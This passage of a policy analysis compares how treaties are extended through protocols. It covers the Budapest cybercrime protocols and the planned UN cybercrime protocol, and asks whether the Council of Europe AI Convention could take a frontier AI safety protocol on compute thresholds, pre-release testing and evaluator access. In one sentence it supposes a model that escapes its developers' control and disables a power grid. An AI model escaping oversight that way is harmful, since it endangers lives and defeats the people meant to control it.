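| Slovakia and Japan | Convention | Slovakia | None |
| Slovakia and Serbia | Convention and First Protocol | Both | None |
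| Japan and Serbia | Convention and Second Protocol | Serbia | 45 days to serve the company, then 20 for it to answer |

All six pairs can ask each other to preserve the account data and then request it through mutual legal assistance, but four of the pairs have only these two options.

Suppose the Serbian police are investigating and the page's host is in Slovakia. Both countries treat the publication as a crime, so Slovakia can't refuse to help on the ground that the conduct is legal there. Serbia can also ask for the author's extradition if both countries' laws allow a sentence of at least a year. But Serbia has to get the evidence through the ordinary procedure, which has no deadline, because Slovakia isn't a party to the Second Protocol.

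If the host is in Japan, Serbia can send an order to the Japanese authorities under Article 8, and the deadlines apply. Serbia can't write directly to the company under Article 7, because Japan has opted out of that article. Japan may refuse to help if its law requires the conduct to be a crime in Japan, and it has never promised to criminalize this conduct. The same order would probably succeed in a ransomware case, because the convention already requires both countries to criminalize such attacks.

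If the host is in Brazil, Serbia gets neither benefit. Its membership of both protocols makes no difference to what Brazil has to do.

Serbia therefore shares the offence with Slovakia and the quicker procedure with Japan, but no partner shares both with it. Some of its duties don't depend on partners. For example, it has to punish a person in Belgrade who publishes such a page even if all the readers are in Brazil.

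Counting pairs of parties is a better measure of the protocols' reach than counting parties. A group of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the convention's 82 parties in June 2026 formed 3,321 pairs. The First Protocol's 38 parties made up 46% of the convention's parties but formed only 703 pairs, 21% of the total. The four states that have ratified the Second Protocol form six pairs, or about 0.2%. If all 52 signatories ratified it, the share would be 40%.

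Moldova's ratification of the Second Protocol would add four pairs of states. Moldova has been a party to the First Protocol since 2017, so it and Serbia would be the first two states with both protocols in force between them.

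## Could a treaty be extended without a protocol?

Governments that want the Budapest Convention to do more have three options besides a protocol. They can amend its text, agree in the T-CY on how the existing text applies to something new, or negotiate a separate treaty.

| Route | Who must agree | Who is bound | How long it takes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The Committee of Ministers, then every party | Every party | Unknown, since the parties have never amended the convention | Any part of the text |
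| Guidance note | The parties, meeting in the T-CY | Nobody takes on a new duty | About six months for the first notes | How the parties read the existing text |
| Additional protocol | The negotiating states and the Committee of Ministers, then each state that joins | Parties to the convention that join it | Second Protocol: almost four and a half years from mandate to adoption, and still not in force | New offences, powers and safeguards |
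| Separate treaty | The negotiating states, then each state that joins | Any state that joins, whether or not it belongs to the convention | UN cybercrime convention: five years from the decision to negotiate to adoption, and still not in force | Anything, though the older treaty stays as it was |

### Amendment

Under Article 44 of the Budapest Convention, any party can propose an amendment. The European Committee on Crime Problems gives its opinion, and the Committee of Ministers consults the parties from outside the Council of Europe before deciding whether to adopt the text. The amendment takes effect thirty days after the last party has accepted it.

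The convention has more than 80 parties, and any one of them can block an amendment for all the others if its parliament votes no or never votes. Once the United States had joined, it could have kept the First Protocol's offences out of the convention by doing nothing. Each new member makes amendment a little harder. The drafters seem to have expected this, because the convention's explanatory report describes amendment as a route for fairly minor technical and procedural changes and leaves major ones to protocols.

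Unlike the protocols, an amendment could give all the parties the same rules, depending on the treaty. A draft of the UN's cybercrime convention contains a clause under which an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. An amendment of that kind works much like a protocol and leaves the parties with different rules.

### What can a guidance note do?

The T-CY decided in December 2012 to issue guidance notes and adopted the first of them in June 2013, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime Convention Committee*. A Council of Europe presentation lists 14, on subjects from spam to election interference.

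The notes are possible because the convention mostly defines offences by what a person does to a computer or its data, whatever tool they use. In one of the simplest notes, the parties agree that a "computer system" includes smartphones and tablets, which few people owned in 2001.

The note on ransomware, from November 2022, is more ambitious. It covers the convention's offences, its investigative powers and its rules on co-operation, as well as the tools the Second Protocol will add, according to the Council of Europe's *Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and its Second Additional Protocol*. The convention never mentions ransomware, but its offences fit the stages of an attack fairly well. In the case of the Hungarian furniture maker:

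- The attackers enter the company's network with a stolen password, which is illegal access under Article 2.
- They encrypt its files. Article 4 covers altering or suppressing data without right.
- The machines that cut the wood stop working, and Article 5 covers seriously hindering a computer system in this way.
- A programmer sold the attackers the software, knowing what it was for. Article 6 covers trade in such tools.

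Hungary can therefore ask for help with an offence that every party has already promised to punish. A foreign official who has read the guidance note will find it hard to argue that ransomware is too new for the convention to cover.

The demand for payment is different, because the convention has no offence of extortion. Most countries punish extortion anyway, and police can use the convention's powers to collect electronic evidence of it. But if a state had no such offence, a guidance note could not oblige it to create one. A note also could not oblige states to ban companies from paying ransoms, require hospitals to report attacks, or make software firms fix known flaws. These would be new duties, and states would have to consent to them.

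The T-CY reached a similar limit with orders for subscriber information. In 2017 it adopted a note interpreting Article 18 to mean that a state can order a provider offering services on its territory to hand over such information, even if the provider stores it abroad. This reading was already generous and could go no further, so the parties wrote Article 7 of the Second Protocol to reach other providers.

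Guidance notes also carry limited legal weight. A court may treat them as evidence of what the parties think the treaty means, but it tries people under national law, and a note does not fill a gap in a country's penal code.

The T-CY has started on AI in the same cautious way. A working group has drafted a study of how AI affects cybercrime and electronic evidence, and was due to present the final version in October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). In June the T-CY also adopted a joint statement on AI-generated child sexual abuse material with the committee that oversees the Council of Europe's treaty on child sexual abuse. This work is cheap compared with negotiating a treaty, but the T-CY relies on voluntary contributions, and funding for the project that supports it was due to run out by January 2027.

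### A separate treaty

Russia, which never joined the Budapest Convention, sought a new treaty through the UN and submitted a draft in 2017. The General Assembly voted in December 2019 to start work on one, against the wishes of the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's members. According to the European Commission, negotiators held eight formal sessions between February 2022 and August 2024. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024.

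A separate treaty can include states that stayed out of the older one. When the EU signed the UN convention in October 2025, 112 UN members were outside the Budapest Convention, according to EU Reporter's *Commission signs UN Convention to step up the fight against cybercrime* (2025). The UN convention's negotiators could also add offences that Budapest lacks, such as grooming children online, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds of crime.

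The UN negotiations took a lot of effort to produce a text that otherwise largely follows Budapest. Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026), in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, point out that small countries had to take officials off cross-border cases to attend. They think the final compromises owed more to exhaustion than to agreement. They also doubt that the UN convention will be much use without the United States, which has not signed and which, together with a few allies, holds most of the electronic evidence that investigators want.

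Pavlova and her co-authors say that many more countries joined the Budapest Convention once the UN talks had begun, because joining no longer looked like taking a side against a UN treaty. That is plausible, but the convention's membership had been growing steadily for years, and the Council of Europe was helping many of the same countries prepare to join.

### The UN convention's planned protocol

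Governments are already discussing a protocol to the UN convention, although the convention has only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. Russia has not yet ratified it and plans to do so with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

The idea came out of a dispute over the list of offences. Russia had wanted the convention to cover terrorism, extremism, drug and arms trafficking and many other offences, but most of these were gone by the final session in 2024. At that session, the Russian Federation (2024) said that the only alternative to a broad list was a protocol, and that the General Assembly should promise one in a resolution. It added that Western delegations had earlier suggested that such offences could go into a protocol.

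Russia got its resolution, and the committee that drafted the UN Convention against Cybercrime now has a mandate to negotiate a protocol on, among other things, "additional criminal offences as appropriate", according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The committee is due to hold its first session on the protocol in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027 and another in New York in 2028. The EU still calls the protocol "possible", as in the title of the Council of the EU's *Presidency note for the possible Protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026).

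#### What China and Russia want to add

China has proposed offences involving terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling and intellectual property, according to Anjum and Abdalla. It also wants states to punish people who intentionally spread false information using AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using those services.

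Russia's draft is broader, covering public disorder, statements about history, inducement to suicide, offences involving personal data, and the criminal use of AI, as well as the subjects Russia failed to get into the convention. A catch-all clause would preserve the criminalisation of any other intentional unlawful act that is committed through a computer system and causes substantial harm. The draft also has sections on electronic surveillance, undercover operations online and searches on behalf of a foreign state, although the Russian Foreign Ministry had earlier expected the protocol to contain only offences.

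The UN convention, like the Budapest Convention, is technology-neutral, so it already covers much criminal use of AI. A gang that uses a chatbot to write phishing emails still commits fraud, and a separate AI offence would add little except perhaps a heavier sentence.

China's offence of spreading false information would be new, because the UN convention doesn't make lying online a crime. Russia's 2021 draft included a similar offence of creating and using digital information to mislead users, but negotiators removed it. The Chinese version is narrower because it applies only where someone uses AI, but that limit will matter less as more people use AI to write and edit what they post. The offence would also leave governments to decide what is false.

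Some states could get foreign help with such cases even without a protocol. The UN convention lets them request electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to FIRE, Malaysia's parliament has passed a bill that sets a sentence of up to seven years for making certain deceptive computer-generated content with intent to break another law. Another state can still refuse to help if its own law allows the content. A protocol would weaken that ground for refusal between the states that joined it, because they would all have promised to make the conduct a crime.

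Both proposals, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, address people who misuse AI rather than how the systems themselves are tested or controlled. Pavlova and her co-authors expected Russia and others to use AI provisions partly to gauge potential support for an AI safety treaty.

#### What other governments want

The United States says talks on a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention are premature and that states should first decide whether they need one, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador are willing to go ahead with something more limited than Russia's draft. Brazil has raised the use of technology in violence against women and children, but it opposes adding offences that lack broad agreement among states. Algeria is more interested in faster exchange of evidence and joint investigations, while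 Sierra Leone wants judges in the country that receives a request to review it.

The EU wants an assessment of what is missing before anyone drafts new offences. Norway would leave out crimes that a computer does not materially change, such as a drug sale arranged by text message. Britain has proposed asking whether the convention is insufficient and, if so, whether other international agreements leave a gap.

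Britain's test would easily settle the case of the phishing gang, because the convention already covers fraud. It works less well for China's offence. No other global treaty requires states to punish AI-generated falsehoods, so there is a gap of sorts, but governments would still have to decide whether such speech should be a crime. They faced the same question about racist speech in 2001, and evidence of gaps would not have resolved it.

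### Is it too early for a protocol?

The critics' main argument is that nobody has used the UN convention yet. Anjum and Abdalla say states should learn where the gaps are by applying it, rather than add offences in response to perceived threats. Organisations outside government also don't know what part they will have in overseeing the treaty. Talks on this failed in January 2026, when Russia and the African Group opposed open participation and the EU, Japan and others supported it, according to GI-TOC, which researches organised crime. In its *GNI Submission to the European Union’s call for evidence* (2026), the Global Network Initiative asks the EU to have this settled before talks on the protocol's substance begin. The group, whose members include technology companies and civil-society organisations, would rather the protocol strengthen the convention's human rights safeguards than widen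 its scope.

Russia answers that the harm is already happening. In its 2024 statement, it cited the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, which it said the attackers had prepared using communications technology. African and Asian governments with large numbers of online fraud victims also have reason to be impatient. But fraud is already an offence under the convention, so bringing the convention into force would probably help most of those victims more than negotiating a protocol.

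Starting work on a protocol early can work. The UN negotiated three protocols alongside its convention on organised crime, and nearly every country has since joined the one on human trafficking. Tennant (2024) thinks this is a poor precedent because those negotiators planned the protocols from the start. The cybercrime committee had spent no time on a protocol when Russia's allies took up the idea.

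The Budapest protocols are a closer comparison. The Committee of Ministers adopted the First Protocol twenty months before the convention took effect, to deal with an argument left over from the negotiations. The Second Protocol followed a decade of practice and a survey of how mutual legal assistance was working, so its drafters had a much better idea of what investigators lacked. Waiting seems to help governments identify the right problem, but it doesn't make them quicker to join. Governments did not ratify the Second Protocol quickly, and the First Protocol took effect sooner.

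The planned UN protocol looks more like the First Protocol. It too began as a way to postpone a disagreement about offences, and its drafters cannot draw on any experience of using the parent treaty.

### Does the prospect of a protocol help the parent treaty?

Leaving a disputed subject to a protocol can help governments finish the parent treaty. The United States could join the Budapest Convention because racist speech was in a separate instrument that it did not have to join. The promise of a protocol probably also made it easier for Russia to accept a UN convention without most of the offences it wanted, and the General Assembly adopted the text by consensus.

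The protocol's effect on ratification is harder to judge. Article 62 of the UN cybercrime convention requires at least 60 parties before the conference of the parties can consider a protocol for adoption, so even a finished draft might have to wait for years. States that want the protocol therefore have a reason to ratify and to persuade others to do so. In May 2026 a Russian deputy foreign minister urged more countries to join and called the protocol a near-term priority, according to TASS's *Russia urges UN member states to join cybercrime convention*.

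Opponents have a harder choice, because ratifying brings the number of parties closer to 60 but also gives them a vote. If the parties can't reach consensus, adoption requires two-thirds of those present and voting, so 21 of 60 voting parties could block a protocol. The EU's 27 members could do so alone if they had all joined. An opponent that doesn't ratify has no vote, though it could still refuse to join the protocol.

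Pavlova and her co-authors expect democracies to be less willing to join if authoritarian governments dominate the follow-up talks. The low number of ratifications fits this, but it isn't good evidence yet. The convention has been open for signature only since October 2025, and the UN's organised crime convention, which also needed 40 ratifications, took almost three years to enter into force. American reluctance has other causes, including domestic opposition to the convention itself.

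For now, the prospect of a protocol probably makes the states that hold most of the evidence slower to join. They have little to gain from a longer list of offences, and they can already cooperate with one another under the Budapest Convention.

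## Can the Council of Europe's AI convention take a safety protocol?

Governments could add a safety protocol to the AI Convention much as they extended the Budapest Convention, and the preamble leaves room for one. No one seems to have formally proposed one yet. The convention is not in force, and it excludes national defence and much of the research that goes into a new AI system, during which some safety problems first appear.

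### What the convention requires

The AI Convention applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from design to retirement. Suppose a city uses one to decide who gets housing benefit. If the city's country is a party to the convention, that country must protect applicants' privacy and guard against discrimination. Applicants must be able to learn enough about the decision to contest it, and an independent body must oversee compliance.

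The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) describes these duties as applying existing human rights to AI, without creating new rights. A government can rely on laws it already has, and it decides how strict to be based on how severe and how likely the harm is.

The drafters mostly had everyday uses of AI in mind, such as credit, recruitment and policing. But they also drew on the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the AI Safety Summit in 2023, and some of the convention's articles are relevant to frontier AI.

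Article 16 is the AI convention's closest provision to a safety rule. As reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), it requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. These must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after any significant change. The Council of Europe suggests that testing could involve giving independent auditors access to parts of the system. Each party must also assess for itself whether it needs to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

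Article 12 provides for measures to promote reliability, which the drafters took to include safety, robustness and cybersecurity. In their comments on Article 15, they recommended that, where appropriate, AI systems have built-in limits that the systems can't override. This is close to what people who work on frontier AI mean by keeping a system under control. But the recommendation is only guidance, and it concerns systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights.

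A government could therefore already cite the convention as a reason to make companies test their frontier models. But it could also decline, saying that testing was not appropriate, and other parties would find it hard to prove otherwise. A protocol could take away that discretion.

### Does it cover private companies?

Under Article 3, parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

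Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Overheid.nl. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets common rules for AI in its member states. The other 18 signatories had made no declaration by 23 October 2026.

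This choice matters for safety because private companies develop most frontier AI. If a protocol kept this choice, a state could meet a duty to test frontier models by inviting companies to test them voluntarily. To prevent this, the drafters would need to state that the new duties apply to companies in every state that joins.

### What do the exclusions leave out?

The convention's exclusions for research, national security and national defence differ in strength. Suppose the convention is in force and a company in Oslo develops a frontier model, uses it internally for a few months and then releases it. Norway's intelligence service and army buy copies.

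| Activity | Does the AI Convention apply? | What could a protocol do? |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains and tests the model without affecting anyone outside | Mostly not, because of the research exclusion | Attach duties to a later release, or set a wider scope for its own parties |
| The company runs a test in which the model could get into a hospital's records | Yes, because the test could interfere with people's rights | Set firm rules for such tests |
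| Staff use the model before its release | Unclear | Define when a model counts as "made available for use" |
| The company releases the model | Yes | Make testing compulsory |
| The intelligence service uses it to protect national security | Norway does not have to apply it | Add duties, if governments agree |
| The army uses it for national defence | No | Nothing, because defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit |

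The research exclusion covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is narrower than it looks, because the drafters expected a system that is later released to comply in principle with the convention in its design and development too. Article 16 also provides for testing before first use. A protocol could therefore require certain tests as a condition of release without contradicting the convention.

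A model that the company never releases is harder to cover. Its staff might use it for months to write software or help design the next model. The convention does not define "made available", which could include any use for real work, including by the developer's own staff. A company would probably argue that internal use is still research.

A protocol could settle this for its own parties by explicitly covering internal use. An opponent might object that such a protocol would change Article 3, so every party to the convention would have to accept it. The First Protocol is only a partial precedent, because the Budapest Convention did not address racist speech, while the AI Convention expressly excludes some research. A protocol that created a separate duty and left Article 3 unchanged would be easier to defend.

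The national security exclusion is legally simpler. The convention lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, but doesn't require them to. States could therefore accept duties covering these activities in a protocol, though the wording of the exclusion suggests that many would refuse. The exclusion covers the activity, not the model, so even if an intelligence service uses a model, the version offered to the public in Oslo would still have to comply.

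The exclusion for defence comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's scope, so a safety protocol could not remove the exclusion by defining a wider scope. Governments that wanted rules for military AI would have to negotiate them elsewhere.

### Is frontier safety within the convention's purpose?

The convention exists to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters stressed that it was not meant to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such", or every aspect of how people develop and use them.

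Most frontier-safety duties could still fit within the convention. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or escapes its developers' control and disables a power grid, people may die, and states have a duty under human rights law to protect life. The preamble also encourages governments to consider wider risks, including those to human health and the environment. The drafters made the convention cover the whole life of a system so that it would deal with future risks as well as current ones.

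A protocol would be harder to justify if it limited a technology without reference to its possible effects on people, for example by setting a fixed cap on the computing power used to train any model. Supporters could defend the cap as a precaution, but they would have to explain which rights it protected and why a narrower rule would not be enough.

### Did the drafters expect further instruments?

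According to the preamble, the convention "may be supplemented by further instruments to address specific issues" in the lifecycle of AI systems. The drafters' commentary on the preamble does not explain what they had in mind, but earlier versions give some indication.

When the Committee of Ministers told the negotiators what to produce, it referred to additional binding or non-binding instruments. The Council of Europe's revised "zero draft" of 2023 mentioned "further binding or non-binding instruments" on the application of AI in specific sectors. By December 2023, the draft referred to further instruments on specific issues in the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI systems, without specifying whether they would be binding.

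Dropping "binding or non-binding" probably changes little, because "further instruments" can include both. The other changes are more helpful to a safety protocol. The 2023 zero draft would have suited an instrument on AI in medicine or policing better than one on frontier AI, which isn't specific to any sector. The later wording also covers developing AI, whereas the zero draft covered only applying it. The drafters may have made these changes for other reasons.

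The sentence gives nobody a new power, and governments could negotiate a protocol without it. Its value is mostly political, because a government proposing a protocol could point out that every signatory had agreed to a text that anticipated additions.

### Who could start and adopt a protocol?

The AI Convention has no article on how to make a protocol, but the tasks of its Conference of the Parties include considering the convention's "possible supplementation". Article 46 of the Budapest Convention gives its parties a similar task, and the T-CY relied on it to start work on the Second Protocol. The Conference could probably start work on a safety protocol the same way, but it cannot meet until the convention is in force.

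The Committee of Ministers could ask a group of experts to draft a safety protocol now, without waiting for the AI Convention to take effect. It adopted the First Protocol before the Budapest Convention took effect. The Committee began the AI Convention by asking a group of experts for a draft. It also allowed 11 non-member states to take part in those talks as observers, and sent the draft to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) before adoption, as letters published by PACE (2024) show.

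| Step | Who decides | Part played by states outside the Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the work | The Committee of Ministers or, later, probably the Conference of the Parties | No vote in the Committee, but parties to the convention take part equally in the Conference |
| Drafting | Government experts | Observers, if governments follow the AI Convention's example |
| Adopting the text | The Committee of Ministers | No vote |
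| Joining | Each state, for itself | Free to join or stay out, once they have accepted the convention |

The United States therefore could not vote on adopting a safety protocol, even if it had ratified the convention. It could still have a lot of influence during the drafting if other governments wanted it to join, as it did in the negotiations on the Budapest Convention.

The explanatory report mentions "amending protocols" as a way to make major changes to the convention. Like amendments under Article 28, these normally need every party's consent, so an additional protocol would be the easier route.

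The Council of Europe's *Modèle de clauses finales pour les conventions, protocoles additionnels et protocoles d'amendement* (2017), a set of optional standard clauses, shows how an additional protocol might work. As with the Budapest protocols, a state would have to join the convention first or at the same time. The suggested threshold is five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, the same as the AI Convention's. On these terms, the protocol could not take effect before the convention, because the five states that brought the protocol into force would also have joined the convention, and that would be enough to bring the convention into force.

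The standard clauses for additional protocols don't cover reservations, so the drafters of a safety protocol would need to write their own clause. The AI Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, similar to the one in the Second Protocol. This strict limit is workable because the convention's duties are already flexible. If a protocol had firmer duties and no opt-outs, fewer governments might join, but generous opt-outs could leave it as weak as parts of the First Protocol.

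### When could the convention take effect?

The convention had 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. It did so on 15 May, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Ratification by the EU would count towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council. Its 27 member states all are, but they have not signed the convention individually and do not plan to ratify it. For now, the three ratifications have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of these have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not.

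Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have also signed. One of them could supply the fifth ratification, but even if all five ratified, three Council of Europe members would still have to ratify before the convention could enter into force.

An analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reported by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026), gives two explanations for the delay in ratification. The first is that signing brings governments some credit for supporting human rights in AI, while ratifying means work for ministries and often a vote in parliament. The second is that governments may worry that the Conference of the Parties will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate a strategically important industry. The first explanation fits what happened with the Second Protocol. The second is plausible, but the Conference can only make recommendations, which parties must consider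 in good faith but need not follow.

Signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under the general law of treaties. Most of the convention's machinery has to wait until it is in force:

- The Conference of the Parties cannot meet or adopt its rules of procedure, which it must do by consensus within a year.
- Parties do not have to report on what they have done. Each one's first report is due within two years of its becoming a party.
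- The Committee of Ministers cannot invite states that took no part in the negotiations, such as India and South Korea. Existing parties will have the same veto over invitations as under the Budapest Convention.

Governments could draft a safety protocol in the meantime, but, much like the drafters of the planned UN protocol, they would have no reports showing where the convention falls short.

### How much more could the EU accept?

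The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) specifies that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. This applies only to the convention, so it does not stop the EU from joining a protocol with stricter rules. The decision also shows that the EU was able to ratify first because its main AI law was already in place and it could present the convention as largely overlapping with that law.

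A protocol could be just as easy for the EU if it followed the AI Act, which already has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. If the protocol went further, the EU would have to change its law. Individual governments could not easily add the missing rules themselves, because the AI Act generally sets the same rules for the whole EU. A German law that imposed extra tests on frontier models, for example, could conflict with the Act.

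The EU's declaration on private companies also covers less of an AI system's lifecycle than the convention does. It applies to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, but doesn't mention companies that only train or test them. If a safety protocol imposed duties during training or testing, the EU would have to check whether its existing law was enough and might need a different declaration.

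The EU took 20 months from signature to ratify the convention, even without new legislation. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A protocol would probably need Parliament's consent too, and any change to the AI Act would be a further step.

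#### Could EU members join separately?

The Council concluded that only the EU should become a party to the AI Convention, because the convention overlaps so much with EU law. It wants to decide case by case whether the same should apply to future agreements on AI.

The EU and its members can sign the same protocol. On 14 October 2026, for example, Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg signed a Council of Europe protocol on confiscating criminal assets, alongside the EU and five other states, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026). A safety protocol that followed the standard clauses would be more complicated, because states such as France would first have to join the AI Convention itself.

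A dispute over votes could lead EU member states to join the convention themselves. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its members. If all 20 other signatories joined with one vote each, the EU would hold 57% of the total. One sustained objection from another party would be enough to block the arrangement, since the rules of procedure require consensus. If the EU fails to get its 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose that member states join alongside the EU. They could then join a safety protocol too, if EU law allowed it.

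Separate membership would matter most if a protocol covered national security. EU treaties leave that subject to the member states, and under the Council's decision, the Commission may not discuss or take a position on national security uses of AI in the Conference. The EU therefore could not commit French or German intelligence services to a protocol's rules, so France and Germany would have to do so themselves.

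## What would a frontier AI safety protocol require, and which states would have to join?

A safety protocol would probably have to make AI companies test their most capable models, let outsiders check the results, report serious incidents, and stop when a government tells them to. Researchers have worked out versions of these duties, mostly for new global treaties. None of the proposals discussed here would use the AI Convention, and no government or Council of Europe body seems to have suggested using it.

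Membership is the bigger problem. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States, which has signed but not ratified the AI Convention, and China, which has done neither.

### Proposals for treaties on frontier AI

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes a framework convention on AI, a treaty with broad duties that later protocols make specific. The treaty would list protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps with a deadline for each. The AI Convention only mentions that further instruments may follow, so its parties could leave it unchanged indefinitely.

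Deadlines are meant to prevent long gaps between a treaty and the agreements that build on it. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN's climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. Two protocols to the UN's biodiversity convention took about as long. The Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only four months after its parent treaty.

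A deadline can get governments to start talking, but it can't make them agree. Villalobos and Maas accept that states may ratify a vague convention and then refuse the protocols that would make it effective. Many parties to the Budapest Convention have likewise not joined its protocols.

They chose not to build on the AI Convention because, in their view, it pays too little attention to the risks of advanced models and has too many exceptions. They also expect some states to stay out of a treaty written mostly by others, as Brazil did with the Budapest Convention until 2022 and India still does.

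*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) lists nine possible protocols. Three would spread the benefits of AI through wider access, global public goods and a fairer distribution of income. Four would address concentrated power, manipulation, military use and threats to public safety. The other two concern how humanity should make decisions about AI and how it should prepare for questions such as whether an AI system could be sentient.

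The public-safety protocol would come first in the negotiations, because the harm it addresses could be catastrophic and might come within years. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which could depend on outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model |
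| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

A Council of Europe protocol could include the licensing tier fairly easily, since national authorities could issue the licences under common standards. A joint laboratory would need computers, staff and a budget. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also suggest a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and an adjudicator, whereas neither cybercrime protocol created a new institution.

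More recent proposals cover enforcement in more detail. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes auditing the models, security and risk management of any developer whose training runs exceed a set size. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development.

Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would require states to halt large training runs, restrict some research, and keep AI chips from countries that did not join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national rules with institutions modelled on the nuclear inspection agency and the non-proliferation treaty, and adds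 a joint AI project for the United States and its allies.

On 1 December 2026, ministers from some EU governments also called for a global pact on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which cites Politico. Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate the pact, and his government had already proposed putting external evaluators in AI laboratories. The ministers do not appear to have suggested using the AI Convention, although the EU has ratified it.

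### What duties would a protocol contain?

The First Protocol added a disputed subject to the Budapest Convention, and the Second added a channel for co-operation. A safety protocol would need to do some of both, and one of its duties would have no real precedent in either protocol.

#### A threshold for covered systems

Most proposals define the systems they cover by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and officials can estimate it because training requires many specialised chips. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carry systemic risk, so the EU would probably accept that threshold most easily.

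Defining the threshold, like defining racist material for the First Protocol, requires governments to agree on the limits of a disputed subject. The First Protocol's definition has not changed in more than twenty years, but a compute threshold becomes outdated much sooner because better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer calculations. Under one proposal, states would review the figure at least once a year, and some researchers would do it every couple of months.

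#### Testing before release

The AI Convention requires testing only "where appropriate". A protocol could make testing compulsory above the threshold, and every party would then need a law that imposed it on companies. The First Protocol also tells states what their own law must contain, but it dealt with speech that the Budapest Convention had left out, while the AI Convention already covers frontier models once companies release them.

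Enforcement would also be harder. A court can read a post and decide whether it urges violence, but nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. Britain's AI safety institute has said that evaluations can't certify this. A small change in a question's wording can alter the result, and testers can't foresee every way someone might misuse a model. Even a worrying result may be hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon.

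Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would make AI companies produce evidence that their models are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must. A modest protocol could require companies to run certain tests, report the results and explain why they consider a model safe to release. Other countries would benefit directly, because companies usually sell the same model in many of them.

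#### Access for outside evaluators

Suppose Britain's institute wants to check whether an American model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Second Protocol addresses a similar problem, in which an authority in one country needs something that a company in another country holds. Drafters of an AI safety protocol could copy Article 7 and let the institute approach the company directly, or copy Article 8 and send the request through the American government.

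An AI evaluator's request would be very different from that of a detective who wants one customer's name for one investigation. The evaluator may want a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and permission to retrain it, without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model, so companies and their governments would be far more reluctant to share them than a customer's phone number.

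Some tests need no special access, because evaluators can question the model as any customer would. For deeper tests, Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to examine only models developed in their own country. In that case, governments would have to recognise one another's results. They would be placing a lot of trust in the institute in the developer's country, and some countries don't have an institute.

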